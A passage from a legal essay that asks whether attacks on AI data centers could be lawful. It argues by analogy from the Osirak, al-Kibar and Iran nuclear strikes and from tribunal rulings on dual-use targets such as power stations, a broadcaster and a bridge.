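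Other defenders looked for a justification outside self-defense. Anthony D'Amato argued that the raid did not breach Article 2(4) because Israel took no territory and left Iraq's government in place, though he thought Israel owed Iraq compensation. His reading would let a state bomb any foreign data center as long as it did not occupy the site or overthrow the government. But the drafting history of Article 2(4) and the International Court of Justice's 1949 Corfu Channel judgment support a ban that includes small operations.

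Yoram Dinstein rejected the claim of self-defense but thought the Osirak raid lawful because Israel and Iraq had technically been at war since 1948. Ruys answers that the UN Charter's ban on force still applies between states that are not fighting, whether or not they have signed a peace treaty. No state in the UN debates accepted the state of war as a justification, and Israel mentioned it mainly as evidence of Iraq's hostility.

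### Did the raid slow Iraq down?

After the Gulf War of 1990–91, UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons program. Some writers took this as proof that Israel had been right to bomb Osirak, and argued that Saddam Hussein might have had atomic warheads in 1991 if the reactor had survived.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found instead, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), that the raid triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before. The raid also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, and the new program was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make nuclear weapons. If she is right, the program that inspectors found in 1991 was partly a response to the raid, so its discovery cannot by itself vindicate the raid. However, nobody can say how far Iraq would have got with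 the reactor intact, so her findings do not prove that the raid brought an Iraqi bomb closer.

This history bears on necessity, because force is hard to justify as necessary if it is likely to make the threat worse. It would be unfair to judge the Israeli government of 1981 by what historians learned thirty years later, but a government planning such a strike today has less excuse, since it can read the research. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief, warns that strikes may halt a program temporarily but can also drive it underground and create a false sense of security.

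### Al-Kibar and the silence of other states

On the night of September 5–6, 2007, at least eight Israeli aircraft dropped about 17 tons of bombs on a building in the Syrian desert, according to The War Zone's *Israel Details Long Secret Raid On Syrian Nuclear Reactor*. The building housed a nearly finished nuclear reactor that Syria was constructing with North Korean help, as Chachko explains in *The Al-Kibar Strike* (2018). Syria had not reported the reactor to the IAEA.

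Israel refused to comment and offered no legal justification. Syria complained to the UN of aggression but did not admit what it had lost. JNS's *Israel officially confirms 2007 strike destroying Syrian nuclear reactor* quotes a Syrian state media report that the Israeli jets had dropped munitions on deserted areas and caused no damage. President Assad later acknowledged a hit on a military site but denied it was a reactor. Israel's military first formally acknowledged the strike in March 2018, according to RFE/RL's *Israel Admits Destroying Syrian Reactor In Move Seen Aimed At Iran* (2018).

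Few states protested the 2007 strike on al-Kibar, which could matter for customary law. The International Law Commission says that a failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that states accept it as law, provided that they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

Chachko thought it unwise to assume that silent states had approved, but suggested that some might tolerate a strike on a secret military reactor close to the attacker's border if it was the last chance to remove an existential threat. Kevin Jon Heller disagreed in *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence* (Opinio Juris, 2018). He pointed to the Nicaragua judgment, in which the International Court of Justice said it could not attribute to states legal views that they do not put forward. Israel had never claimed that the strike was lawful self-defense, so other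 states had no legal claim to answer. Israel might even have thought the strike was unlawful and gone ahead anyway.

Chachko replied that, under the Commission's commentary, a reaction may also be called for when a practice harms a state's interests, whether or not anyone has offered a legal justification. She is right about the commentary, but Heller has the better argument about al-Kibar. Silence can count as agreement only if states know what they are agreeing to, and in 2007 neither government would confirm that Israel had destroyed a reactor.

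Israel acknowledged the al-Kibar strike in 2018, which settled the facts, but it still made no legal claim. Jewish News' *Israel confirms it carried out strikes on 'Syrian nuclear reactor' site* quotes the military chief, Gadi Eisenkot, as saying that Israel "will not tolerate construction that can pose an existential threat". This is a statement of policy, and the court in the Nicaragua case distinguished such statements from claims about what the law allows.

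States were largely silent about the al-Kibar strike at first, but in 2012 the Non-Aligned Movement condemned it as a flagrant violation of the UN Charter. The Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran*, an analysis of the later strikes on Iran, finds no appreciable support in either reactor case for a new right to stop a hostile state from acquiring weapons of mass destruction.

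A state that secretly sabotaged a foreign data center might likewise escape protest, especially if the victim was embarrassed about what the site was for, but it would not gain a legal right to do so again. To change the law, it would have to claim that right openly and persuade other governments to accept it, which Israel tried and failed to do in 1981.

### From a reactor to a data center

If a state attacked a data center to prevent a training run from succeeding, it would also be acting against something that did not yet exist. When Israel struck Osirak, Iraq still had to obtain bomb material, build a weapon and decide to use it. For an AI model, the steps between the facility and an armed attack may be harder to identify, because the same model could help to design weapons or answer customers' emails. States condemned the raid on Osirak even though they understood what a nuclear bomb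 could do, so an attacker citing a vaguer threat would probably have a weaker case.

If the attacker could show that the rival's army had commissioned the model, the site might be a military objective under the purpose criterion. But the attacker would still need a legal basis for using force at all, and Israel failed to establish one for Osirak.

Some of the objections to the Osirak raid would be weaker for a data center. No equivalent of the IAEA inspects training runs, so the accused government could not point to years of satisfactory inspections, and the attack would not undermine an existing safeguards system. The attacker might say that bombing was the only way to be sure. But unless the accused government had joined a treaty limiting training, it would have had no duty to admit inspectors, and its secrecy would be poor evidence that it intended to attack anyone.

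A state attacking a data center could adapt Israel's argument about timing. Its reason for striking early would be that bombing may achieve little once engineers have copied the finished model elsewhere, rather than that the site would become radioactive. The attacker could nearly always say that it had to strike before training ended. If that were enough to justify force, any state could bomb a rival's data center during training without showing that an armed attack was coming. Israel claimed much the same right in 1981, and other states refused to recognize it.

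## The strikes on Iran's nuclear program, 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. They attacked Iran again in February 2026, on a much larger scale. The UN Security Council, which had unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, did not condemn the attacks in either year. The two governments also made an argument that had played little part in 1981, that they were already at war with Iran and so did not need to show that a new Iranian attack was coming.

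### Twelve days in June 2025

Before dawn on June 13, 2025, about 200 Israeli aircraft attacked Iran, along with drones from secret bases inside the country, according to media reports cited in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*. They struck nuclear sites, missile stores, radars and airfields, and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. Iran responded by firing ballistic missiles at Israel. On June 22, the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. A ceasefire ended the fighting on June 24. A United Nations official told the Security Council that, by June 21, Iran's health ministry had counted 430 people killed in Iran and the Israeli authorities had counted 25 killed in Israel.

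Israel attacked while Iran and the United States were still negotiating. Security Council Report (2025), a group that monitors the Council, noted that a sixth round of nuclear talks was due in Oman on June 15. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the Israeli operation a "unilateral action" and said the United States was not involved.

Both sides could cite IAEA findings. At the end of May 2025, the agency estimated that Iran had just over 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. No other state without nuclear weapons enriched uranium that far. Bombs typically use uranium enriched to about 90 percent, and going from 60 to 90 takes little extra work. After further enrichment, the stock would have been enough for about nine bombs, so Iran was much closer to a bomb than Iraq had been in 1981. On June 12 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. But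 the agency also said it had no credible indications that Iran was still running an undeclared, structured nuclear program like the one it had pursued until the early 2000s. The Iranian legal scholar Shahram Zarneshan adds that the agency had repeatedly reported having no conclusive evidence that Iran was diverting nuclear material to military use.

### Imminent attack and the last window

Israel gave its reasons in a letter from its foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, which the UN circulated as *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon, 2025). Sa'ar wrote that Israel was acting against an "existential and imminent threat". He said reliable intelligence showed that Iran had greatly accelerated its secret weapons work in recent months. He also said that Iran planned to build 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years, and that its supreme leader,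 Ali Khamenei, had said less than a month earlier that Israel "must be eradicated". Sa'ar argued that diplomacy had failed and that this was "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons".

These claims meet most of the criteria for the last-window reading of imminence, but they differ on what the last chance is meant to prevent. Schmitt's version requires a last chance to stop an attack that is almost certain, while Sa'ar described a last chance to stop Iran from acquiring a weapon. He also claimed to be forestalling missile and proxy attacks, but gave no date or plan for any such attack. As Just Security noted, he did not mention Article 51 or expressly invoke self-defense.

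Within hours of the first strikes, Marko Milanovic, an editor of the European Journal of International Law, called them "almost certainly illegal" on the journal's blog, EJIL: Talk!. According to Middle East Eye, he wrote that most international lawyers consider force against a more distant threat "legally untenable". He argued that Israel's case failed even under the broadest version of anticipatory self-defense he thought legally plausible, because there was little evidence that Iran had "irrevocably committed itself" to a nuclear attack on Israel once it had a bomb. Al Jazeera's *Are Israel's attacks against Iran legal?* reports that he also did not see how force could have been the only option left that day.

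This dispute is partly about facts and partly about law. Israeli intelligence had reportedly learned that Iran was preparing to test the assembly of a weapon under cover of the talks. Outsiders cannot check that report, and the IAEA had not found such work. Even if the report was true, the legal disagreement would remain. Milanovic would still ask for evidence that Iran had decided to use the weapon, while Israel's defenders would infer the danger from the weapon together with decades of threats.

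Some scholars defended Israel's attack. CERL, a center for ethics and the rule of law at the University of Pennsylvania, published a defense by Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie and a later post that reached the opposite conclusion. Articles of War's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* treated the nuclear program as Israel's best legal argument, stronger than the wider threat from Iran. The Lieber Institute analysis that found no support for a new right against weapons programs also concluded that the strikes were not lawful self-defense. It then considered whether the aim of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons might at least reduce the attackers' responsibility.

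A state that bombed an AI data center would have even less evidence of what its target was for. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and enrichment to 60 percent is hard to explain as fuel for ordinary power stations. A state could not tell what a rival's processors were for by counting them.

### Collective self-defense

The United States explained its strikes in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025). Dorothy Shea, then in charge of the US mission, claimed the right of collective self-defense on Israel's behalf. The aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and to stop it from "obtaining and using a nuclear weapon". She cited more than four decades of Iranian attacks, many of them through armed groups, but did not claim a new attack was imminent.

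A state that helps another in collective self-defense has no better right to use force than the state it is helping. If Israel's attack on June 13 was unlawful, Iran was entitled to respond in self-defense, and Israel's allies could not use force to stop a lawful response. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) rejects the American claim on the ground that no Iranian armed attack preceded the Israeli operation, so the United States had no attack to help repel. Iran called the claim "legally unfounded" in a letter to the UN Security Council (2025).

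Under the Nicaragua judgment, the victim state must also ask for help. Shea wrote only that the United States had acted in close coordination with Israel. The State Department said in April 2026 that Israel had requested U.S. help in the conflict.

### The continuing-conflict argument

Shea described Israel's attack as part of "the latest stage of this international armed conflict". Two Israeli law professors, Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, had made this argument in full in *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, before Israel sent its letter. They agreed with Milanovic that preventive force against a distant threat is unlawful, but thought he had asked the wrong question because, in their view, Israel and Iran had been at war since at least October 2023.

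Cohen and Shany gave three reasons for treating the conflict as ongoing. Iran had surrounded Israel with armed groups that had been fighting it for 20 months. It had also attacked Israel directly with hundreds of missiles, in April and October 2024. And its leaders kept threatening to strike again. In February 2025 an Iranian general promised a third missile attack "at the right time". Cohen and Shany thought it artificial to separate the proxy war from the direct exchanges, or the exchanges from the pauses between them. They borrowed a test from an ICRC commentary, under which a conflict ends only when one can reasonably rule out renewed fighting. If the conflict had not ended, Israel did not need a new justification under Article 51 for each attack.

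Cohen and Shany argue only that the timing rule for self-defense should be looser once a war is under way. In their view, a state that is already defending itself may launch a surprise offensive without waiting for the enemy's next attack, and it may respond to a sharp rise in the danger, such as an enemy close to assembling a nuclear weapon. Yoram Dinstein, who had defended the Osirak raid because Israel and Iraq were technically at war, went further and held that necessity and proportionality in self-defense govern only the initial decision to fight. Cohen and Shany prefer the more common view among today's scholars, that both tests apply throughout the war.

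Milanovic replied that Israeli leaders had described their purpose as preventing a future nuclear attack, so he saw no reason to reinterpret it as responding to attacks already under way. He also could not see how "the occasional Hezbollah or Houthi missile" made it necessary or proportionate to bomb nuclear facilities and kill Iran's military leadership. The American law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell disputed that an armed conflict was under way when Israel attacked. She said in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* that armed conflict means organized fighting between two sides, and that there was none at the time.

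The borrowed test is a weak point in the argument. The ICRC uses it to decide how long the law of armed conflict protects people, and for that purpose it makes sense to assume that a war continues through a lull. Cohen and Shany acknowledge the test's origin but think it also affects the law on the use of force. If it does, a rule that protects prisoners and civilians during a lull would also permit a government to resume bombing.

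Their argument is more persuasive for 2024, when the two countries' attacks on each other came days or months apart, than for June 2025. It also does not resolve the proportionality problem that Milanovic raised, which they themselves call the more difficult legal question.

### How governments responded in 2025

The United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Saudi Arabia strongly condemned Israel's attack. The Non-Aligned Movement also condemned it, according to a petition by international law scholars on Völkerrechtsblog. The United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself. When the Security Council met on June 13, its members mostly called for restraint and diplomacy, according to the United Nations' *Meeting in Wake of Israeli Air Strikes on Iran*.

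Prothom Alo's *Debate rages over legality of Israel's attack on Iran* reports that several experts were troubled by the Western statements, which seemed to them to support an unlawful idea of self-defense. But nobody disputes that Israel has a right to defend itself. A government that affirms this right has not said that it covers an attack on a weapons program, and can later deny having accepted that it does.

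### The killing of nuclear scientists

Israel is believed to have killed at least 14 nuclear scientists in June 2025, according to reports cited by Georgia Tech. Sa'ar told the Security Council that the operation had targeted "key individuals involved in Iran's efforts to achieve nuclear weapons". The law of armed conflict determines whether the killings were lawful, and the same rules would protect researchers working on a military AI project.

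The legality of attacking a scientist depends largely on whether the scientist belongs to the armed forces. If so, the enemy may attack at any time, whatever the scientist's duties, unless he or she has surrendered or is out of action. A salary from the defense ministry does not by itself make someone a member of the armed forces. Articles of War's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* says that civilians, by contrast, lose their protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Harm to a civilian while taking part is also not counted in the proportionality assessment.

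An article in JUSTICE, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, defends Israel's targeting and treats nuclear scientists who worked for the Iranian defense ministry as direct participants in hostilities. According to Zarneshan, Israel reasoned that the scientists were central to a program that might produce weapons of mass destruction, and therefore central to the hostilities. He considers this an expansive and one-sided reading of the law.

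The ICRC published guidance on direct participation in 2009. It sets three conditions:

1. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
2. It must cause that harm in a single step, or be an integral part of a specific operation that does.
3. The act must be designed to cause that harm in support of one side and at the other's expense. What counts is the objective purpose of the act, not the person's state of mind.

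Weapons research usually fails the second condition, because other people still have to build the weapon, decide to use it and launch it. The guidance lists scientific research and design as examples of indirect participation. However, some experts the ICRC consulted doubted that this could hold in extreme cases, such as that of the nuclear weapons experts of the Second World War, whose knowledge might have decided the conflict. The guidance does not bind states, and the United States says that parts of it do not reflect customary law.

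Even under a wider test, Israel needs the continuing-conflict argument here too. If there was no armed conflict before June 13, the scientists could not have been taking part in hostilities when the first bombs fell. Israel would also have to explain why someone asleep at home was taking a direct part in hostilities at that moment.

An AI researcher at a private company who helps train a model for the army would usually remain a civilian under these rules. This would usually be true even if nobody else could make the training run work, although an attacker would probably then cite the doubt about the wartime bomb-makers. An engineer who adjusts a unit's targeting software during an operation is much more likely to be taking a direct part in hostilities. An attacker may hit a data center that has become a military objective while researchers are working inside, but it must count them as civilians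 when it assesses proportionality.

### The attack of February 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. They now aimed to destroy its missiles, missile factories, navy and other security infrastructure, and to keep it from getting nuclear weapons. An Israeli air strike killed Khamenei the same day. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel, US targets and neighboring states. Its targets in the Gulf included Amazon data centers. A ceasefire paused the war on April 8, according to ThePrint.

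In *The Legality of Operation Roaring Lion* (2026), the Israeli military (IDF) defends its killing of Khamenei by arguing that he was a lawful target as commander in chief of Iran's armed forces. This does not show that Israel was entitled to attack Iran, so the IDF also argues that the operation was part of a conflict that had already lasted years.

The American explanation for the strikes kept changing. Space War reported that the White House press secretary cited the "cumulative effect" of Iranian threats and the president's "feeling, based on fact" that Iran posed an imminent danger. According to Just Security, Rubio seemed to suggest that Israel was about to attack anyway and that Iran would then have retaliated against US forces, though he later backed away from this. His first version would make imminence very easy to establish, because one ally could prepare an unlawful attack and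 the other could cite the expected retaliation as its reason for striking first.

In the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), the US ambassador, Michael Waltz, claimed that the United States was acting both in collective self-defense of Israel and in its own self-defense. He wrote that any analysis of the imminence of the threat from Iran "must account for its decades of consistently malign foreign and domestic conduct", which he traced back to the 1979 seizure of the US embassy in Tehran.

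Marc Weller rejected this use of history. In *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force the new normal* (Weller, 2026), he wrote that a state may act in anticipatory self-defense only when its adversary has readied its forces for an immediate attack and decided to launch it, and that a generally hostile posture is not enough. His example of a lawful first strike was Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt, which he considered a response to a large attack that Egypt was preparing.

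The evidence of an imminent attack was also thin. Shortly before the war Rubio had said that Iran was "not enriching right now", and in March the director of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned, writing that Iran had posed no imminent threat. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, by a lawyer who had helped to draft earlier US letters of this kind, cites both statements. It also notes that, according to the Omani mediators, technical talks were due to continue the following week. The attackers reportedly chose the date because they had a chance to kill Khamenei, which may explain the timing but is not evidence that Iran was about to attack.

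Israel again argued that time was running out. *The attack on Iran at the UN* (Meletis, 2026) quotes its letter of March 10, which warned of a stage at which "effective defensive intervention would no longer be possible". Israel had called June 2025 the last chance to act, yet it had another eight months later. The first claim may still have been honest, since the June strikes may have set Iran back and given Israel more time. But such claims are hard to test, and a government could make them repeatedly. The owner of a bombed data center can also rebuild, and the attacker could then make the same claim to justify a second strike.

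The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *The Legality of the Joint Kinetic Operation* (2026), an advocacy group's defense of the operation, adds that two years of smaller Iranian attacks together amounted to one continuing armed attack. In the Oil Platforms case, the International Court of Justice considered whether a series of incidents might together count as an armed attack, but found that the incidents in that case did not. The theory also requires the attacks to be ongoing, and Dorf on Law's *Trump's War Against Iran Violates International Law* (2026) points out that Iran's attacks on American and Israeli targets had ebbed since June 2025.

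### A war without a new justification

On April 21, the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, said that the United States did not rely on imminence. In the department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), he argued that the United States and Iran had been in an armed conflict for years, and at least since June 2025. He cited well over 100 attacks on US personnel and facilities by Iran and its partners between 2021 and 2024. He described the June ceasefire as only a pause for negotiations, because neither side had decided to end the conflict and both were planning for more fighting. He wrote that a state in an ongoing conflict does not have to reassess necessity and proportionality in self-defense.

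The former drafter of US letters had already answered much of this in March. An armed conflict determines whether the targeting rules apply, but it does not make anyone's use of force lawful. Russia had been in an armed conflict with Ukraine since 2014, and nobody would say that this excused its invasion in 2022. The comparison is fair against a government that relies on the conflict alone, but it is a weaker answer to Cohen and Shany, who claim that Israel, unlike Russia, was already acting in lawful self-defense.

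It is also unclear whether the war had stopped. Rubinstein wrote that none of the parties had declared an end to hostilities, but in June 2025 the US secretary of defense had announced "a cease-fire agreement and the end of the 12-day war".

Rubinstein's main authority is a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, who was then the State Department's legal adviser, the job Rubinstein later held. Egan said that a state lawfully fighting an armed group does not have to reassess before each new strike whether an attack is imminent, so long as hostilities have not ended. Rubinstein applies this to conflicts between states, and to necessity and proportionality as well as imminence. Extending it to necessity and proportionality is much harder to defend, because Egan also said that year that uses of force in self-defense must be necessary to address the threat that gave rise to the right. Rubinstein did add that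 the operation would meet the necessity and proportionality requirements if they applied.

In a footnote, he also revived the last-window reading. He wrote that the last effective chance to protect a population from nuclear attack would come before the hostile state obtains a weapon. If that is the rule, a state may strike before its rival has the means to attack, and the last-window reading differs little from allowing preventive force.

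### The reaction to the second attack

More than 100 international law experts signed a letter stating that the February 28 strikes clearly violated the UN Charter, according to CPNN's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn*. Shany and Cohen, who had thought Israel's position arguable in 2025, wrote in March of an emerging scholarly consensus that the new operation was unlawful. They also observed that many Western governments had reacted mildly, and suggested that the law might have to change. In reply, Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* called the attack a war of aggression.

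UN Secretary-General António Guterres condemned both the strikes and Iran's counterstrikes. Spain, and at first Britain, restricted military cooperation with the United States. The Security Council, where the United States has a veto, adopted a resolution on March 11 that condemned Iran's attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan. Verfassungsblog's *Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause* (2026) criticizes the resolution for not mentioning the American and Israeli campaign that came first.

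Kevin Jon Heller could explain other states' silence after the al-Kibar strike by saying that they had no legal claim to answer. That explanation is weaker for the strikes on Iran, because the United States claimed a right under Article 51 in public and in writing. Governments that dislike the claim have a reason to object openly, and some did. Those that sympathized mostly avoided endorsing a particular theory, so neither attack has established a right to destroy a weapons program in advance. Still, the mild reaction suggests that a powerful state can make such an attack and face few diplomatic consequences.

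The continuing-conflict argument could apply to attacks on AI data centers between states with a long record of violence. Suppose A and B exchanged missiles two years ago and have fought through armed groups ever since. Under Rubinstein's theory, A could bomb a data center in B without showing that an attack was coming or that destroying the site was necessary, although the targeting rules would still apply. Under Cohen and Shany's theory, A would have to connect the data center to the threat it was already fighting and keep the strike proportionate to that threat. Neither theory helps a state that has never fought the rival whose AI project it fears. The United States and China have spied on each other's computer networks for years, but espionage is not an armed attack, and neither state has an earlier war with the other to resume.

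## Power stations, a broadcaster and a bridge: how tribunals have judged dual-use targets

No court is known to have ruled on an attack on a data center. The nearest cases concern power stations, a television studio and a bridge that both armies and civilians used. All arose in wars already under way, so the lawyers applied the targeting rules. They had to decide whether each target was a military objective and how much weight to give the civilians who depended on it.

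### Iraq's power grid, 1991

In January 1991 a US-led coalition began bombing Iraq to force it out of Kuwait. Iraq's power stations were among the targets because they supplied air defenses, command posts and weapons factories. They also supplied homes, hospitals and waterworks. The Pentagon told Congress in 1992 that it could not cut off the military users and leave the civilian supply running.

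Much of the harm came after the bombing. Pumps and treatment plants stopped without electricity, and a UN mission led by the Finnish diplomat Martti Ahtisaari found in March 1991 that sewage treatment had almost ceased. Sewage was flowing into rivers that people drew water from. After surveying Iraqi households that August, the epidemiologist Alberto Ascherio and colleagues estimated in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1992 that about 46,900 more young children than normal had died between January and August 1991. They attributed these deaths to the war and trade sanctions together, so the figure does not isolate deaths caused by the loss of power.

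No international tribunal ruled on the strikes. Some critics accepted that the coalition had chosen lawful targets but argued that it had caused excessive long-term harm to civilians. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, reviewed this criticism and cited a proposal by the British scholar Françoise Hampson to change the definition of a military objective so that attackers would have to consider the likely cumulative effect on civilians. By contrast, W. Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer, thought the definition was already too narrow because it neglected economic targets such as export industries.

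### The Serbian broadcaster, 1999

At 2:20 a.m. on April 23, 1999, during its air campaign against Yugoslavia, NATO bombed the Belgrade studio of RTS, Serbia's state broadcaster. The bombs killed between 10 and 17 civilians. NATO hit the building deliberately, in a coordinated attack that also struck radio relay towers and transformer stations.

NATO said the Yugoslav army sent its communications through civilian networks and that RTS facilities relayed signals for the army and special police. Its officials also described the broadcasts as propaganda that kept President Slobodan Milošević in power. Two weeks before the strike, NATO had suggested that Yugoslav television would be acceptable if it carried six hours of Western news a day. That suggestion weakened the military explanation, since RTS facilities would have been just as useful to the army whatever news they broadcast.

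In June 2000, the ICTY committee advised the prosecutor not to open a criminal investigation. It thought the attack was legally acceptable insofar as NATO was trying to disrupt military communications. Propaganda alone would probably not have made the station a military objective, because damaging public morale or a government's political support gives no definite military advantage. The committee made an exception for media that incite crimes, as a radio station had done during the Rwandan genocide. By this reasoning, a data center that only hosts a government's propaganda is a civilian object.

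The committee accepted that disrupting communications was NATO's main aim, and found the deaths "unfortunately high" but not "clearly disproportionate". Proportionality is hard to assess here because RTS reportedly resumed broadcasting within hours and NATO had expected the interruption to be brief. The committee answered that the strike should be judged as part of an attack on a whole communications network, which no single strike could disable.

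Sedlák and Turaj (2026) take a stricter view in *The Legal Limits of Urban Infrastructure Bombardment*, writing that an attacker must weigh civilian harm against the advantage of the specific attack, not the aims of the campaign. Britain took a position between the two when it ratified Additional Protocol I, saying that it would consider the advantage of an attack "as a whole". It seems reasonable to assess several coordinated strikes together if none would work alone. But if the assessment covers an entire war, an attacker could excuse almost any single strike. The same dispute would arise over strikes on a cloud provider that keeps copies of an army's data at several sites.

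Amnesty International called the bombing a deliberate attack on a civilian object, according to IWPR's *'Nato Case'* (2000). CBS News reported that the committee had not interviewed the people who directed or carried out the campaign. According to IWPR, the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, replied that she, unlike Amnesty, needed evidence that would prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Her answer is fair, but it also means that her decision not to investigate is weak evidence that the strike was lawful.

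NATO officials reportedly told Amnesty that a specific warning would have endangered the pilots, but foreign journalists had apparently heard that an attack was coming. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, blamed Yugoslav officials for leaving staff in the building, and a Serbian court later jailed the station's director for failing to evacuate it. However, the committee noted that civilians near a military objective still count in the proportionality assessment even if their own government failed to move them.

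### The Hirgigo power station, 2000

On May 28, 2000, during a war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, two Ethiopian jets dropped seven bombs on Eritrea's Hirgigo power station, about ten kilometers from the port of Massawa. The station was complete but still in testing, and had only briefly supplied power to two towns. Eritrea filed a claim for compensation with the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, an arbitration body that the two governments had set up after the war. A majority of the Commission dismissed the claim in 2005.

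Ethiopia said its pilots had been aiming at anti-aircraft missiles, but the Commission did not believe this. It therefore had to decide whether the power station itself was a military objective. Eritrea argued that its forces had their own generators and that its Defense Ministry used no more than four percent of the country's non-military power supply.

The majority held that power stations usually qualify as military objectives because a state at war needs electricity for communications, transport and industry. It made an exception for a station that supplies only hospitals or other users with no effect on the war. Hirgigo was not yet supplying Massawa, so the majority relied on the purpose criterion. An Eritrean electricity official had testified that the old plant serving Massawa was "on its last legs". The majority inferred that Hirgigo would replace it and power the port and naval base,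 and held that Ethiopia did not have to wait until the station was operating.

The majority also found that destroying the station offered a definite military advantage, partly because economic losses would put pressure on Eritrea to end the war. This is the most criticized part of the award. Just Security objects that this reasoning removes the word "military" from "military advantage", since bombing almost anything valuable might push a government toward negotiations.

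The Commission's president, Hans van Houtte, disagreed with the result. He argued that Ethiopia had the burden of showing how the station would contribute to military action, and that a general statement about cutting power to offices in Massawa was not enough. He also noted that Ethiopia had never bombed the port or the old plant that actually supplied it. He wrote, "International law does not permit bombing first and justification later". Because Ethiopia denied having planned to attack the station, he reasoned, it could not have weighed the likely damage beforehand.

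Van Houtte would also have found the attack disproportionate, given the station's expected benefits to civilians and the cost and time of repairs. The majority did not weigh these losses. It thought that no question of proportionality arose, because Eritrea had not alleged any civilian casualties and the damaged plant was a military objective.

This reasoning could matter a great deal for data centers. If a whole data center counts as one military objective, destroying its civilian customers' servers would not count as damage to civilian objects. It would count if each component is a separate object, as Alcala and Nasu argue. The award also supports attacking a nearly finished data center before the enemy's army moves in, but the attacker should have better evidence than the majority required. Just Security says a reasonable commander must be able to conclude that the army will use the building,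 not just that it could be converted.

In the same set of awards, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission found Ethiopia's attacks on the Harsile water reservoir unlawful, even though the bombs did no damage. Article 54 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacking drinking water installations in order to deny civilians water, and the Commission held that this ban was also customary law. Electricity has no comparable protection of its own, although a power cut can also stop the water supply.

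### The Old Bridge at Mostar, 1993

All day on November 8, 1993, a tank of the Croatian Defence Council (HVO), a Bosnian Croat force, shelled the centuries-old bridge at Mostar in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The bridge collapsed soon afterward. The Bosnian army had used it to move troops and supplies to the front line, and residents of a Muslim enclave had relied on it for food and medicine. The ICTY later tried Jadranko Prlić and five other Bosnian Croat leaders for crimes including the bridge's destruction.

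Extracts that Tribess reproduces in *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Prlić et al* show how the judges disagreed. In 2013 the trial chamber found that the bridge was a military target, but that the harm to civilians was disproportionate. The attack had left the enclave almost completely isolated and had a "very significant psychological impact" on Mostar's Muslims. A majority of the chamber held that the attack was wanton destruction not justified by military necessity.

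The chamber counted the effects of losing the bridge but did not mention anyone killed by the shelling of the bridge itself. It also did not explain how it balanced those effects against the military advantage, an omission that JusticeInfo's *Was the destruction of Old Mostar Bridge a war crime?* criticizes. The chamber noted that the HVO destroyed another bridge a few days later, which cut the last river crossing. That should affect the judgment of the first attack only if the HVO planned or could have foreseen the second.

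Jean-Claude Antonetti, the presiding judge, dissented. He could not see how proportionality applied, because if the bridge was a military objective it had to be destroyed, and there was "no such thing as proportionate destruction". But the proportionality rule concerns harm to civilians, not how much of the bridge the attacker destroyed.

In 2017 the appeals chamber reversed the finding on the bridge. It reasoned that the crime required destroying property without military necessity, and that the bridge was a military target whose destruction offered a definite advantage. The trial chamber had not found that the attack destroyed any other property. The appeals judges did not reassess proportionality, so their decision does not establish that the harm to civilians was acceptable.

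Judge Fausto Pocar thought the majority had confused two questions. He agreed that the bridge could be a military objective, but argued that a disproportionate attack is unlawful and so cannot be justified by military necessity. He seems right about the targeting rules. The majority's approach leaves a gap in the criminal law, because someone who destroys a vital civilian service may escape conviction if prosecutors charge only the destruction of property.

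### The warrants over Ukraine's grid, 2024

The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offenses, has dealt with excessive civilian harm more directly. In March 2024 it issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders, Sergei Kobylash of the long-range air force and Viktor Sokolov of the Black Sea Fleet (Marchuk, *Justice for Victims of Missile Attacks in Ukraine*, 2024). In June it issued warrants for Sergei Shoigu, the former defense minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff (International Criminal Court, *Situation in Ukraine*, 2024).

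The warrants concern missile strikes on Ukrainian power plants and substations between October 2022 and March 2023. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were directed against civilian objects. They also found reasonable grounds to believe that, for any installations that were military objectives, the expected civilian harm would have been "clearly excessive", according to Courthouse News. A conviction might therefore not require proof that every substation was civilian. The charges also include the crime against humanity of "inhumane acts", according to JusticeInfo's *ICC: Arrest warrants for the heads of the Russian army*.

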